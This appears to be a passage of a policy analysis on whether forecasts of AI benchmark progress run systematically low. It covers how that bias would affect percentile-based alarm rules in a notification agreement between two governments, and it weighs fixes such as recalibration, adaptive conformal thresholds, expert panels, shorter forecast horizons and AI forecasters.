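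Once a benchmark is popular, developers work on it directly. Anthropic often lists SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, and Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to raise scores on it. Other benchmarks are easier than they look. Some forecasters thought OSWorld would require good vision, but models can do many of its tasks without using the graphical interface. On FrontierMath, a model can sometimes guess the answer from an informal argument.

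Even a statistical method that assumes an S-curve tends to overestimate the difficulty of new benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates are probably too high for the newest benchmarks, because almost all the available scores come from the flat beginning of the curve.

Selecting benchmarks that are hard for current models doesn't always lead to fast progress. The adversarial robustness benchmark in Steinhardt's contest was hard for the models of its time, but scores rose more slowly than forecast, perhaps because companies put less effort into it. Still, if selection is a major reason forecasts are too low, practice alone won't remove the error. The error would be largest on new benchmarks, and would return whenever two governments replaced a saturated benchmark with a harder one. They would have to do so often, since *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites research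 that found nearly half of sixty benchmarks saturated.

### A speed-up that forecasters expected to fade

AI progress accelerated in 2024. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, although the data from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI also found that METR's time horizon grew 40% faster from October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

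Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up by fitting several curves to early data and checking how well each predicted later scores. On three of four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and a flatter one for the rest. The fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and can't use outside tools, a setup that developers haven't focused on in training.

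In early 2025, it wasn't clear that the faster pace would last. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. On the index, a halfway forecast would be 11.5 points a year, so actual progress of 15 points a year would be 1.3 times that.

LEAP's experts seem to have expected a much sharper slowdown. Their median FrontierMath forecasts from the summer of 2025 imply that the log-odds of the score would rise by about 1.3 a year until that December, then 0.5 a year until the end of 2027 and 0.3 a year until 2030. Some slowing was reasonable, since faulty problems can keep scores below 100%. But if the experts had expected the pace they forecast for late 2025 to continue, their forecast for the end of 2027 would have been about 86% instead of 55%.

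The speed-up can't explain the 2022 misses, which came before it. If it explains the later ones, forecasts should stop being too low once people accept the faster trend, and should become too high if progress slows.

### A dozen misses, or two or three?

Forecasts are systematically too low only if they fall short on many independent questions, and benchmark results are far from independent. Epoch AI compared how models ranked on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

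These figures overstate how far forecasting errors move together, because they include progress that every forecaster expects, such as a 2025 model beating a 2019 model on almost any test. The relevant question is whether models that do unexpectedly well for their release date on one benchmark also do so on others. Zhu comes closer to answering it, using 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks in his study. A single factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and still accounted for about 60% after Zhu removed the part of each score that release date predicted.

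One advance can probably make forecasts miss on several benchmarks. If the errors on twelve benchmarks are correlated with each other at 0.3 to 0.5, they provide only as much information as two or three independent errors. At 0.5, even a thousand benchmarks would provide no more information than two independent errors.

### Bias or a run of shocks?

One possible explanation is that forecasters met a few large shocks in a short time. Minerva, GPT-4, reasoning models and the mathematical results of 2026 account for many of the best-known misses. If upward and downward surprises were equally likely, four upward ones in a row would happen one time in sixteen. Even that figure overstates the evidence of bias, because people remember leaps and forget quiet months. Between the leaps, forecasters sometimes expected too much progress. The July 2021 analysis of Metaculus questions suggested this, and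 Steinhardt's forecast for MATH in 2023 and AI Digest's for SWE-bench Verified were also too high.

The case for bias is that a shock should surprise people only once. XPT participants knew about Minerva when they made their final forecasts, and LEAP's experts knew about reasoning models, yet both groups' forecasts were still too low. There are also other reasons to expect the error to recur, such as the way people select benchmarks. Bias seems the better explanation for errors in forecasts several years ahead, where experts expected a slowdown that hasn't come. Shocks may explain most of the error in forecasts a year ahead.

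### Changes in the measures

Both sides assume that a score means the same thing from one year to the next. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked this assumption using public records on 62 AI systems. METR revised its time horizon test in 2026. Among the seven systems with results on both versions, a doubling on the old version corresponded to an increase of about 2.3 times on the new one. A correct forecast of a fourfold increase on the old version would therefore look too low on the new one, which would show an increase of about 5.3 times.

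The comparison can also depend on the scale used. Six systems had scores on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In log-odds, differences between systems were about equally large on the two tests, but in percentage points they were about 1.3 times as large on MMLU-Pro. The sample is small, and Costa estimates that such a comparison could reliably detect only distortions of about 25% or more.

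METR's time horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record, so a flaw in its tasks could affect most of them. Costa selected the systems by hand, and that share might be lower in a wider sample.

Other measures have changed too. An update in July 2025 changed most of OSWorld's tasks, so the year's starting and final scores came partly from different tests. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a new statistical method for the Epoch Capabilities Index on 4 November 2026, days before Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. The index's 20-point rise in 2026 is a fair test of January's forecasts only if its starting and final scores were calculated with the same method.

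### What would separate the two explanations

Even if forecasts were so biased that three-quarters of surprises were upward instead of half, an analyst would need about 23 independent surprises to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias with a standard statistical test. At two a year, waiting for that many would take more than a decade.

Better-chosen forecasting questions could help explain why forecasts are too low. If forecasts were also too low on WeirdML, where progress hasn't accelerated, acceleration couldn't explain the error there. Researchers could also pick benchmarks at random from a long list, without looking at current scores, and compare the forecasting errors with those on famous hard benchmarks. Smaller errors on the random benchmarks would suggest that the choice of benchmarks is part of the reason.

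Forecasters' revisions would provide evidence of bias even before questions resolve. If a forecast of a benchmark's score next December is unbiased and properly allows for breakthroughs, it should fall a little in each month without one, because less time remains for one to happen, and jump when one comes. Over many questions and several years, the small declines and large jumps should cancel out. If the forecasts rise on average, the forecasters are starting too low.

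## If forecasts run low, does almost every gain count as unexpected?

When forecasts run low, a rule that flags every result above the median forecast will flag nearly every gain. A rule with a 95% threshold will flag fewer. How often it flags a gain depends on how far the forecasts fall short relative to their spread.

### How a low forecast raises the alarm rate

Suppose the forecast of a benchmark score is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with median *m* and standard deviation *s*, so about two-thirds of its probability lies within one *s* of the median. Suppose also that the results of many such questions follow a normal distribution centred on *m* + *b*·*s*, with standard deviation *k*·*s*. Then *b* is how far too low the forecasts usually are, measured in forecast standard deviations, and *k* is how widely the results scatter compared with what the forecasters expected. Perfect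 forecasts have *b* = 0 and *k* = 1.

On any bell curve, 5% of the area lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the centre, so the forecast's 95th percentile is *m* + 1.645*s*. The typical result is *m* + *b*·*s*, which leaves a gap of (1.645 − *b*)*s* between it and the alarm threshold. Dividing that gap by the results' own spread, *k*·*s*, gives

alarm rate = 1 − Φ((1.645 − *b*)/*k*).

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its centre. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(1.645) is 95%. The formula no longer contains *m* or *s*, so it works for both a mathematics test and a hacking test.

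If the median forecast for a benchmark is 56% and *s* is 10 points, the alarm threshold is 72.45%. If results on such questions are typically 66%, *b* is 1. The threshold is then only 6.45 points above a typical result, and 26% of results exceed it.

| Error in the forecasts | Results above the median | Above the 95th percentile | Above the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (*b* = 0, *k* = 1) | 50% | 5% | 1% |
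| One spread too low (*b* = 1, *k* = 1) | 84% | 26% | 9% |
| Two spreads too low (*b* = 2, *k* = 1) | 98% | 64% | 37% |
| Three spreads too low (*b* = 3, *k* = 1) | 99.9% | 91% | 75% |
| Too narrow by half (*b* = 0, *k* = 2) | 50% | 21% | 12% |
| One spread too low and too narrow by half (*b* = 1, *k* = 2) | 69% | 37% | 25% |

Forecasts that are one spread too low raise the share of gains that a median rule flags from half to 84%.

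Forecasts that are too narrow can quadruple how often the 95% rule flags a result as unexpected, even if they aren't too low. But in that case, just as many results fall below the 5th percentile as above the 95th, so a reviewer who checks both ends can tell whether the forecasts are too narrow or too low.

A stricter threshold gives fewer alarms, but a low forecast increases their number by a larger factor. With *b* = 1, about five times as many results pass the 95th percentile as should, and about nine times as many pass the 99th.

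The 95% rule would flag nine gains in ten only if *b* were about 2.9. On the benchmark above, a typical score would then be 85% when the median forecast was 56%. Forecasters have missed by that much, but errors that large would have to be typical.

Test scores cannot exceed 100%, so a bell curve in percentage points fits badly when scores are near that limit. The formula still holds if analysts apply it to log-odds, or to any other scale on which forecasts and results look roughly normal.

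### Watching twenty measures at once

Two governments would probably track many measures, because a gain in one field might not show up in another. Even with perfect forecasts, tracking many measures makes at least one alarm quite likely. If each of 20 independent measures has a 5% chance of an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%.

A round of 20 results would produce one alarm on average, which two foreign ministries could easily handle. If the forecasts were one spread too low, a round would produce about five, and the chance of a round with no alarms would be about 0.2%.

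The parties could restore a 5% chance of any alarm in a round by raising the threshold on each measure to about the 99.7th percentile. But this works only if forecasters estimate that percentile accurately, and few have given much thought to one so extreme. If forecasts were one spread too low, the chance of at least one alarm in a round would climb back to 52%, even with the higher threshold.

In practice, the measures aren't independent, because one better model can raise scores on many benchmarks, and a change in one evaluator's method can affect several measures at once.

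If the errors on every pair of 20 measures had a correlation of 0.5, perfect forecasts would produce at least one alarm in about 34% of rounds instead of 64%. The average would still be one alarm per round, so rounds with any alarms would average about three. Governments would get no notices for long periods and then several at once from the same cause.

Many related gains can arrive at once, as they did in the autumn of 2026. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts on 6 October, each solving a well-known open problem in mathematics. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger solution of the Navier–Stokes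 problem that day than OpenAI's from September. A rule that treated every theorem as a separate measure would have produced hundreds of notices about what was arguably one development, a sharp rise in AI's ability to do mathematics.

### What an alarm is worth

A government that receives a notice wants to know whether something unusual has happened. Suppose 5% of all gains are true jumps, meaning gains that even an unbiased forecaster would have thought very unlikely, and the rule catches 95% of them. Out of 2,000 gains, 100 are true jumps, and the rule catches 95. The other 1,900 are ordinary, and each one that passes the threshold is a false alarm.

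| Ordinary gains that pass the threshold | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (perfect forecasts) | 95 | 95 | 50% |
| 26% (one spread too low) | 95 | 494 | 16% |
| 64% (two spreads too low) | 95 | 1,216 | 7% |

Before any alarm, the chance that a gain is a true jump is 5%. If the forecasts are perfect, an alarm raises that chance to 50%, which might justify a phone call. If the forecasts are two spreads too low, most gains set off an alarm, so an alarm raises the chance to only 7%, and the sensible response is to do nothing.

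These figures depend on how common jumps are, which nobody knows. If a fifth of all gains were true jumps, an alarm would be right 83% of the time with perfect forecasts, 48% with forecasts one spread too low and 27% with forecasts two spreads too low. Low forecasts would still make alarms much less reliable, but an alarm would be some evidence of a jump.

The assumption that the rule catches 95% of jumps is also a strong one. With perfect forecasts, the jumps would have to be about 3.3 spreads above ordinary progress, or 33 points on a benchmark where *s* is 10. The rule would catch only 64% of jumps of two spreads.

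### How many results passed the threshold?

Little has been published, and many reviews compare results only with the median forecast. Prieto doesn't report how many results in the Metaculus tournament passed an upper threshold, and Epoch AI's review of the AI Digest survey for 2025 gives no percentiles for the combined forecast.

On the hacking benchmark Cybench, where the crowd did worst, a 95% rule would not have flagged the result if the organisers had combined that survey's forecasts by taking medians. Respondents gave 80% intervals, which normally run from a person's 10th percentile to their 90th, and 70% of the 130 valid intervals contained the result. At least 70% of those respondents therefore had a 90th percentile at or above the result. The median of their 90th percentiles was also at or above it, so the result could not have exceeded the combined forecast's 95th percentile.

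The same reasoning applies to the other four benchmarks, although Epoch AI may have calculated the share for OSWorld before it corrected the score. It even applies to the revenue of AI companies, which was almost twice the median forecast, because more than half of the intervals (about 58%) contained that result.

The record below includes these results and covers questions up to about two years ahead. The XPT figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* and rest on the assumption that each published probability is the chance of at least as much progress as occurred.

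| Forecast | Results | Above the median | Above the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind for June 2022 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Hypermind for June 2023 | 2 | At least 1 | 1 |
| Metaculus for June 2023 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| XPT superforecasters | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| AI Digest survey for 2025, benchmarks | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| LEAP experts on FrontierMath for 2025 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | At least 14 | 4 |

At least 78% of the results beat the median, and 22% passed the 95th percentile. Using the XPT's experts instead of its superforecasters would lower the second figure to 17%. With *b* = 0.8 and *k* = 1, the formula comes close to these numbers, predicting that 79% of results beat the median and 20% pass the 95th percentile.

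The sample is too small to estimate the alarm rate precisely. Even if all 18 comparisons were independent, four alarms would be compatible with a long-run rate from about 6% to 48%. They aren't independent, because the MATH and MMLU records of 2023 and the FrontierMath result of 2025 each appear twice.

If true jumps made up 5% of gains, about one alarm in five would be right at an alarm rate of 22%. That is a bad record, but it still leaves most gains unflagged. It is roughly true that almost every gain would count as unexpected under a median rule, but this is false under a 95% rule, at least for forecasts a year or two ahead.

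Almost every gain may count as unexpected when a 95% rule is applied to older forecasts. The best FrontierMath score in September 2026 was already around the 98th percentile of what LEAP's experts had forecast for the end of 2027, or about two spreads above their median. If that is a typical error for such forecasts, the rule would flag about 64% of gains as unexpected. But most of the evidence comes from questions whose deadlines haven't passed, where nobody can yet show that a forecast was too high.

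If a forecast is about when something will first happen, small choices by the analyst can determine whether the event is flagged as unexpected. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, and the median answers were 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030. Spreading the 10% evenly from the survey's close in mid-September 2025 to the end of 2027 gives a 4.4% chance by mid-September 2026, the month of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, and a 5.2% chance by 20 November, the date of the Riemann proof. A rule that flagged the earliest 5% of dates would have flagged the first solution, but not if the parties had waited two months for a proof they both trusted.

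Some of the 10% and 20% figures reflected the prize's rules rather than AI's ability. A prize can't be awarded until at least two years after publication, and several of LEAP's more cautious respondents thought this made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible, however good AI became. A government can therefore learn little from these low probabilities about what forecasters expect AI to do.

Even careful writers use "underestimated" loosely. Grey and Segerie describe the 2023 results on MATH and MMLU as further underestimation and report that they fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's forecast, respectively. Neither result would have come close to a 95% threshold, and the MATH score was below his median.

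### Is a predictable miss still a surprise?

Suppose a panel's forecasts have been one spread too low for years, and everyone knows it. A new result is at the panel's 97th percentile, about 1.9 spreads above its median. An observer who corrects for the panel's usual error expected a result one spread above that median, which puts the new result at only about the 81st percentile. With a 95% threshold, the result is unexpected under the panel's forecast but not under the observer's.

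A government accused of hiding an unexpected gain could reasonably argue that if the whole field knows forecasts run low, people should expect another result above the forecast.

Some people did expect a gain like this in mathematics. The evening before Alpöge's announcement, a dinner guest asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years off. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls answering that nobody should be sure of such things anymore. LEAP's more optimistic respondents had often cited a January 2025 public remark by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" a Millennium problem. A quarter of the experts gave AI at least an even chance of solving one by 2030.

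But people who know that forecasts run low still can't tell how low the next one will be. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra writes that her median forecast for METR's time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, while the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20. Within weeks, she thought even 24 hours was much too low.

The median Metaculus forecast for a resolution of the Riemann hypothesis had also moved earlier, from the 2040s in July 2026 to 2035 by mid-November, after OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He thinks it is slightly unfair to judge the forecasters by these numbers, because many people don't keep theirs up to date, but he doubts that they really expected a resolution anywhere near 2026. Claude's own forecast was no better. It gave the proof a 0.05% chance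 within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

The direction of these misses was predictable, but not their size. A rule could include a correction for the predictable part, but that would require a reliable estimate of the usual error, and forecasters as experienced as Cotra have struggled to estimate this for their own forecasts.

The opposing view, based on the purpose of a notice, is that one should go out whenever progress exceeds the forecast that governments are actually using. Grey and Segerie write that organisations decide when to deploy AI on the basis of forecasts that are too low, and that governance systems assume gradual, predictable progress. If a health ministry has planned for 2030 because a panel forecast that date, it will be unprepared for a result in 2026, even if a few forecasting specialists had guessed that the panel was wrong.

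This is a good reason to measure surprise against a published forecast rather than a well-informed specialist's private expectations, but a weaker reason to send a notice for every surprise. The ministry would learn from the first few notices that its planning date was wrong. If the forecasts stayed two spreads too low, it would learn almost nothing new from the tenth, and if it still hadn't changed its plans by then, it would probably ignore later ones.

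People also disagree about what to conclude from a surprising result. One response to the Riemann proof was that the problem may have been easier than people thought, which would make the proof weaker evidence of a leap in AI's ability. Häggström quotes a reply from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who accepted the point but added that much more efficient AI algorithms might also be "easier than expected" to find. If Soares is right, the forecast's error is worth reporting even if the proof is weak evidence of a leap, because forecasts about other hard problems may share the error.

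### When forecasters expect anything

A baseline can also be too high, and then the rule misses more true jumps. The jumps described earlier are each about 3.3 spreads above ordinary progress. If forecasts are one spread too high (*b* = −1), the rule flags only 0.4% of ordinary gains, but it catches 74% of the jumps instead of 95%. If forecasts are two spreads too high, the rule flags almost no ordinary gains and misses almost two-thirds of the jumps.

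This could happen quickly after a shock. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Many researchers consider it at least as important as the Riemann hypothesis. Before the Riemann proof, traders on a prediction market gave about a 5% chance that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028. Within a week, according to Mowshowitz, the price had risen above 50%.

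A resolution late in 2027 would have been right at a 95% alarm threshold at the old price, but an ordinary result at the new one. The market also gave a 16% chance of a verified resolution within the 37 days left in 2026, so a historic mathematical result could have arrived by New Year without passing the threshold. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, because the old price should already have been above 5%. He has no strong opinion on the new price for 2028, but he thinks 16% by New Year is too high.

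A panel of experts may take longer to change its mind than a market. When LEAP repeated its question about AI's impact by 2040 after nine months, the Forecasting Research Institute found that 74% of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% went higher and 11% went lower. A baseline from such a panel would probably keep producing false alarms for some time, while one from a market could stop doing so within days.

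Forecasters can also reduce alarms by becoming less certain. Suppose a group's forecasts are one spread too low and, after a few misses, the group doubles their width without changing the medians. Measured in the new, wider spreads, *b* and *k* are both 0.5, and the alarm rate falls from 26% to about 1%. The medians are still too low, so 84% of results still beat them.

A badly chosen range can have the same effect. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) asked when an AI system working independently would solve one and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035, but the question grouped all dates before 2030 together, and they gave that group 26.5%. The forecast therefore doesn't show whether a solution in 2026 would fall in the earliest 5% of the distribution. A cautious rule would place it only in the earliest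 26.5% and would not be triggered.

The scenario *AI 2027* is a baseline that predicted very fast progress from the start. In 2025, growth in computing power mostly kept up with the scenario, but several other measures fell behind. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, while companies in the scenario had reached that value by June. OpenAI's valuation had been $300 billion in April, so even a two-thirds rise in about six months was slower than the scenario predicted.

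The group behind the scenario now expects AI to outperform the best human research teams in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. If two states adopted that forecast as their baseline and such a system arrived on schedule, neither would have to tell the other, even though this would be the most important notice the agreement could produce. A percentile rule would not require the notice because the system arrived when forecast.

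Some people had picked the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign without predicting when it would be proved. Häggström cites Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who said in 2024 that he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could prove it, because mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of anyone's problems. About a month before the proof, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested it might be solved in 2050. Sutherland's reason for worry would have been just as strong if Tao had suggested 2026.

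## Can the forecasts be corrected before they serve as a baseline?

If forecasts usually fall short by about the same amount, an analyst can recalibrate each new forecast by adding that amount before using it as a baseline. The analyst compares old forecasts with the results, then uses the average error to decide how far to shift the new forecast and the scatter of the errors to decide how wide to make it. In the alarm-rate formula, a perfect recalibration would bring *b* to 0 and *k* to 1.

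The method works only if next year's errors resemble those of past years, and if there are enough past errors to estimate from.

### Four errors from 2025

AI Digest's survey for 2025 included four benchmarks scored in percentages. The last column below shows the forecast errors, calculated from the medians and results that Epoch AI published. The errors are in log-odds so that a corrected forecast can never exceed 100%.

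| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Result minus median, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | −0.55 |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | +1.03 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | +0.57 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | +0.03 |

The mean error is +0.27. Adding it to a new forecast with a median of 56% raises that median to 62%.

However, the four errors have a standard deviation of 0.68, so the standard error of their mean is 0.68/√4, or 0.34. A 95% confidence interval for the forecasters' usual error runs from about −0.8 to +1.4, and the corrected median could be anywhere from 36% to 83%. The analyst can't tell from these data whether to raise the forecast or lower it. Without Cybench, the mean error would be only 0.02.

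The width of the corrected forecast is just as uncertain. If the mean of 0.27 and the standard deviation of 0.68 were exactly right, its 95th percentile would be 84%. The usual statistical adjustment for having only four errors raises that to 91%. If the benchmark started the year at 40%, AI would have to gain more than 50 points that year to trigger an alarm, and the rule would miss most of the jumps it was meant to catch.

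An analyst would need about 26 independent errors for an average error of 0.27 to be twice its standard error. Forecasts from a single year cannot provide that many, however many benchmarks they cover, because their errors are correlated. The analyst would have to pool several years, and the forecasters and benchmarks would both change over that time.

A cautious analyst could apply only part of the correction. Suppose that before seeing the data, the analyst thought the usual error was as likely to be negative as positive, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Combining that belief with the four results gives a shift of 0.12, which raises the median from 56% to 59%. This adjustment is probably sensible, but it would hardly change the alarm rate.

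Forecasters also correct themselves, so adjusting their forecasts for past errors can overcorrect. In 2022, the MATH result was 1.94 higher in log-odds than Hypermind's forecast. An analyst who added this error to a forecast of 70% for the following year would have predicted 94%, but the result was 69.6%. Steinhardt and the Metaculus forecasters had already seen the miss and raised their numbers, so the analyst would have corrected the same error twice. Todd had also corrected his mistakes by the end of 2025, so adjusting his later forecasts for his earlier errors might make them too high.

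### What investors do about low profit forecasts

Stock investors have a similar problem and far more data. Before a company reports its quarterly profit, analysts publish estimates, and investors judge the result against the average estimate, called the consensus. Most companies beat it. In November, MarketWatch's *Profit surprises are normalizing* (2026) reported that 84% of the S&P 500 companies that had announced third-quarter results had beaten the consensus, compared with a five-year average of 78%. By coincidence, at least 78% of the 18 AI results counted earlier also beat their median forecasts.

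Investors seem to allow for this. In the first-quarter season, FactSet (2026), a financial data company, found that shares in companies that beat the consensus rose an average of 1.1% in the days around the announcement, slightly more than usual. Shares usually fall 3.1% after a miss, according to MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations* (2026). If 78% of companies gain about 1% and the rest lose 3.1%, the average change is close to zero, as one would expect if share prices already included the usual beat.

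It is much harder to predict how far companies' profits will exceed estimates than whether they will. In both the third quarter and the first, 84% of companies beat the consensus, as Butters (2026), in *S&P 500 Earnings Season Update*, reported when about two-thirds of companies had announced. But total first-quarter profits were 18.2% above the estimates, while third-quarter profits were only 2.7% above them. An investor who raised every estimate by the five-year average of about 7.5% would have been roughly 10% too low for the first quarter and 5% too high for the third, despite having thousands of past results to learn from.

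A common explanation for the low estimates is that managers guide analysts towards numbers their companies can beat. If so, the bias lasts because people have a reason to maintain it. Nobody has a similar reason to keep forecasts of AI benchmarks low, so past errors in those forecasts are a weaker guide to future ones.

Investors leave the published consensus unchanged and react less when a company beats it. Similarly, a notification rule could keep the forecast unchanged and raise the threshold for an alarm.

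### A threshold that moves after every result

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes a method that can set the threshold for calling a result unexpected without estimating the forecasters' usual error. Each result flagged as unexpected raises the threshold a lot, and each result that isn't flagged lowers it a little.

Let *α* be the alarm rate the parties want, and let *α*<sub>t</sub> be the share of the forecast's probability above the threshold when result number *t* arrives. Let err<sub>t</sub> be 1 if that result triggers an alarm and 0 if it doesn't. The rule for the next result is

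*α*<sub>t+1</sub> = *α*<sub>t</sub> + *γ*(*α* − err<sub>t</sub>),

where *γ* sets the size of the steps. If *α* and *γ* are both 0.05, an alarm changes *α*<sub>t</sub> by 0.05 × (0.05 − 1) = −0.0475, while a quiet result adds 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025.

| Event | *α*<sub>t</sub> afterwards | Alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.05 | 95th percentile |
| One alarm | 0.0025 | 99.75th percentile |
| Then 19 quiet results | 0.05 | 95th percentile |
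| Then 20 more quiet results | 0.10 | 90th percentile |

The last row shows an advantage of an adjusting threshold over a fixed one. If forecasters react to past misses by making their ranges very wide, alarms stop, and the threshold gradually falls until some results pass it again.

Gibbs and Candès prove that the alarm rate must approach the 5% target, whatever the forecasts are and however AI progresses. With these settings, the rate after *T* results differs from 5% by at most 20/*T*. It must be between 3% and 7% after 1,000 results but could be as high as 25% after 100, and after 20 the guarantee rules out no rate at all. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than related methods offer under stronger assumptions, because it holds only on average over the whole series.

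Alarms can also come at the wrong times even when their number is right. Suppose the forecasts are so low that every result is above their 99.75th percentile. The first two results trigger alarms, and from then on exactly one result in twenty does. The alarm rate approaches 5%, as promised, but the alarms depend only on how many results have passed since the last one, so a government would learn nothing about AI from them.

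The method does most harm when progress really accelerates, because each alarm makes the next one harder to trigger. If a forecast has a median of 56% and a standard deviation of 10 points, a score above about 72% triggers the first alarm, but the score must then exceed 84% to trigger a second. After a second alarm, *α*<sub>t</sub> falls below zero, and none of the next 18 results can trigger another, however high they are. With one result a month, the other government would receive no notices for a year and a half, when it would most want them.

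The parties would also have to decide whether different measures share a threshold. If they do, an alarm about mathematics makes an alarm about virology less likely. If each measure has its own threshold and produces one result a year, the effect of a single alarm on that threshold takes 19 years to wear off, and few benchmarks remain useful for that long.

Smaller steps reduce the muting. Gibbs and Candès tested their method on the daily volatility of twelve stocks, with *γ* = 0.005 and a 10% target, and the moving threshold did well on all of them. They plotted four, choosing ones on which a fixed threshold had clearly failed. For Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, the fixed threshold failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the moving one stayed near its target.

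With a 5% target and steps of that size, one alarm would raise the threshold only from the 95th percentile to about the 95.5th. But the guarantee would then allow an alarm rate of 24% even after 1,000 results. That may be acceptable in finance, where a stock produces about 250 results a year. AI forecasting produces far fewer, so the parties would have to choose between a threshold that hardly adapts and one that suppresses real alarms. They could still calculate *α*<sub>t</sub> to check the forecasters, without using it to decide when to send a notice. If it keeps falling towards zero, the forecasts are too low or too narrow.

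### Better forecasters

The parties could give more weight to people with good records instead of adjusting the numbers. However, *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) points out that people who predict no change score well until a rare event happens. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of occurring each year. One forecaster correctly says 2% every year, and another says 0%. There is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without the catastrophe, in which case the forecaster who said 0% will have the better Brier score and be given more weight.

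Sudden leaps in AI are more common than that, but forecasters' track records on AI questions are also short. After a leap, the top-ranked forecasters may be those who understood it or those who are always optimistic. Cotra came third in AI Digest's survey for 2025, but several of her forecasts for 2026 were still too low.

The choice of records matters too. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* notes that Samotsvety's forecasters were relatively bullish about AI transforming technology, while those the Forecasting Research Institute chose for its existential risk survey were more bearish. Both groups had good general records, so an agreement that only asked for "forecasters with a strong record" could produce either baseline.

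Preferring AI experts to generalists would probably help more, at least on benchmarks. In the XPT, results on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the superforecasters' medians and 0.5 above the experts'. These figures rely on the same reading of the published probabilities as before. If errors of that size were typical, a 95% rule would flag 33% of gains as unexpected with the superforecasters' baseline and 14% with the experts'.

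Three related benchmarks are too few to establish either rate, but the difference is large, and the experts also did better on the Olympiad question. Still, 14% is almost three times the intended rate, and the forecasts by LEAP's experts for FrontierMath in 2027 were far too low. Experts in a subject can also misjudge its practical effects, as the virologists did in their forecasts for the laboratory experiment. The parties might therefore want experts for benchmark questions and superforecasters for questions about what people will do with AI.

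### Shorter forecasts

Forecasts for the next few months are usually more accurate than forecasts for several years ahead. Frequent new forecasts would therefore prevent many false alarms, but they could also hide an acceleration in AI progress.

Suppose forecasters expect the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise by 15 points over the next year, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If progress then doubles and the index rises by 30 points, the result is three standard deviations above the forecast and easily passes a 95% threshold.

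Now suppose the forecasters make a new forecast every quarter. They expect a gain of 3.75 points, with a standard deviation of 2.5 if errors in different quarters are independent. The index rises by 7.5 points in the first quarter, which is 1.5 standard deviations above the forecast, or about the 93rd percentile, and this does not trigger an alarm. The forecasters then raise their next forecast to reflect the faster pace, so the same gain in the second quarter is less surprising. By the end of the year, the index has risen twice as much as they first expected, and no government has received a notice.

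Quarterly forecasts also produce four times as many results as annual ones, which means more chances of a false alarm. One-year forecasts seem a reasonable compromise, because recent ones have been fairly accurate and a year is long enough for a sustained change of pace to show.

### Forecasts from AI programs

AI programs can make forecasts much more cheaply than people can. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that such a program is usually a leading model like ChatGPT or Claude inside a scaffold, software that guides the model through a long research process. Two governments could have such a program forecast every benchmark each week. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that a model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week.

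A program can also make a forecast after the fact. If nobody had forecast a benchmark in January, the parties could take a model trained on data from before January, give it only documents from before then, and have it predict the December score. The Financial Times ran this kind of test on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, starting from November 2024. According to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, the program did as well as the market but relied heavily on market prices.

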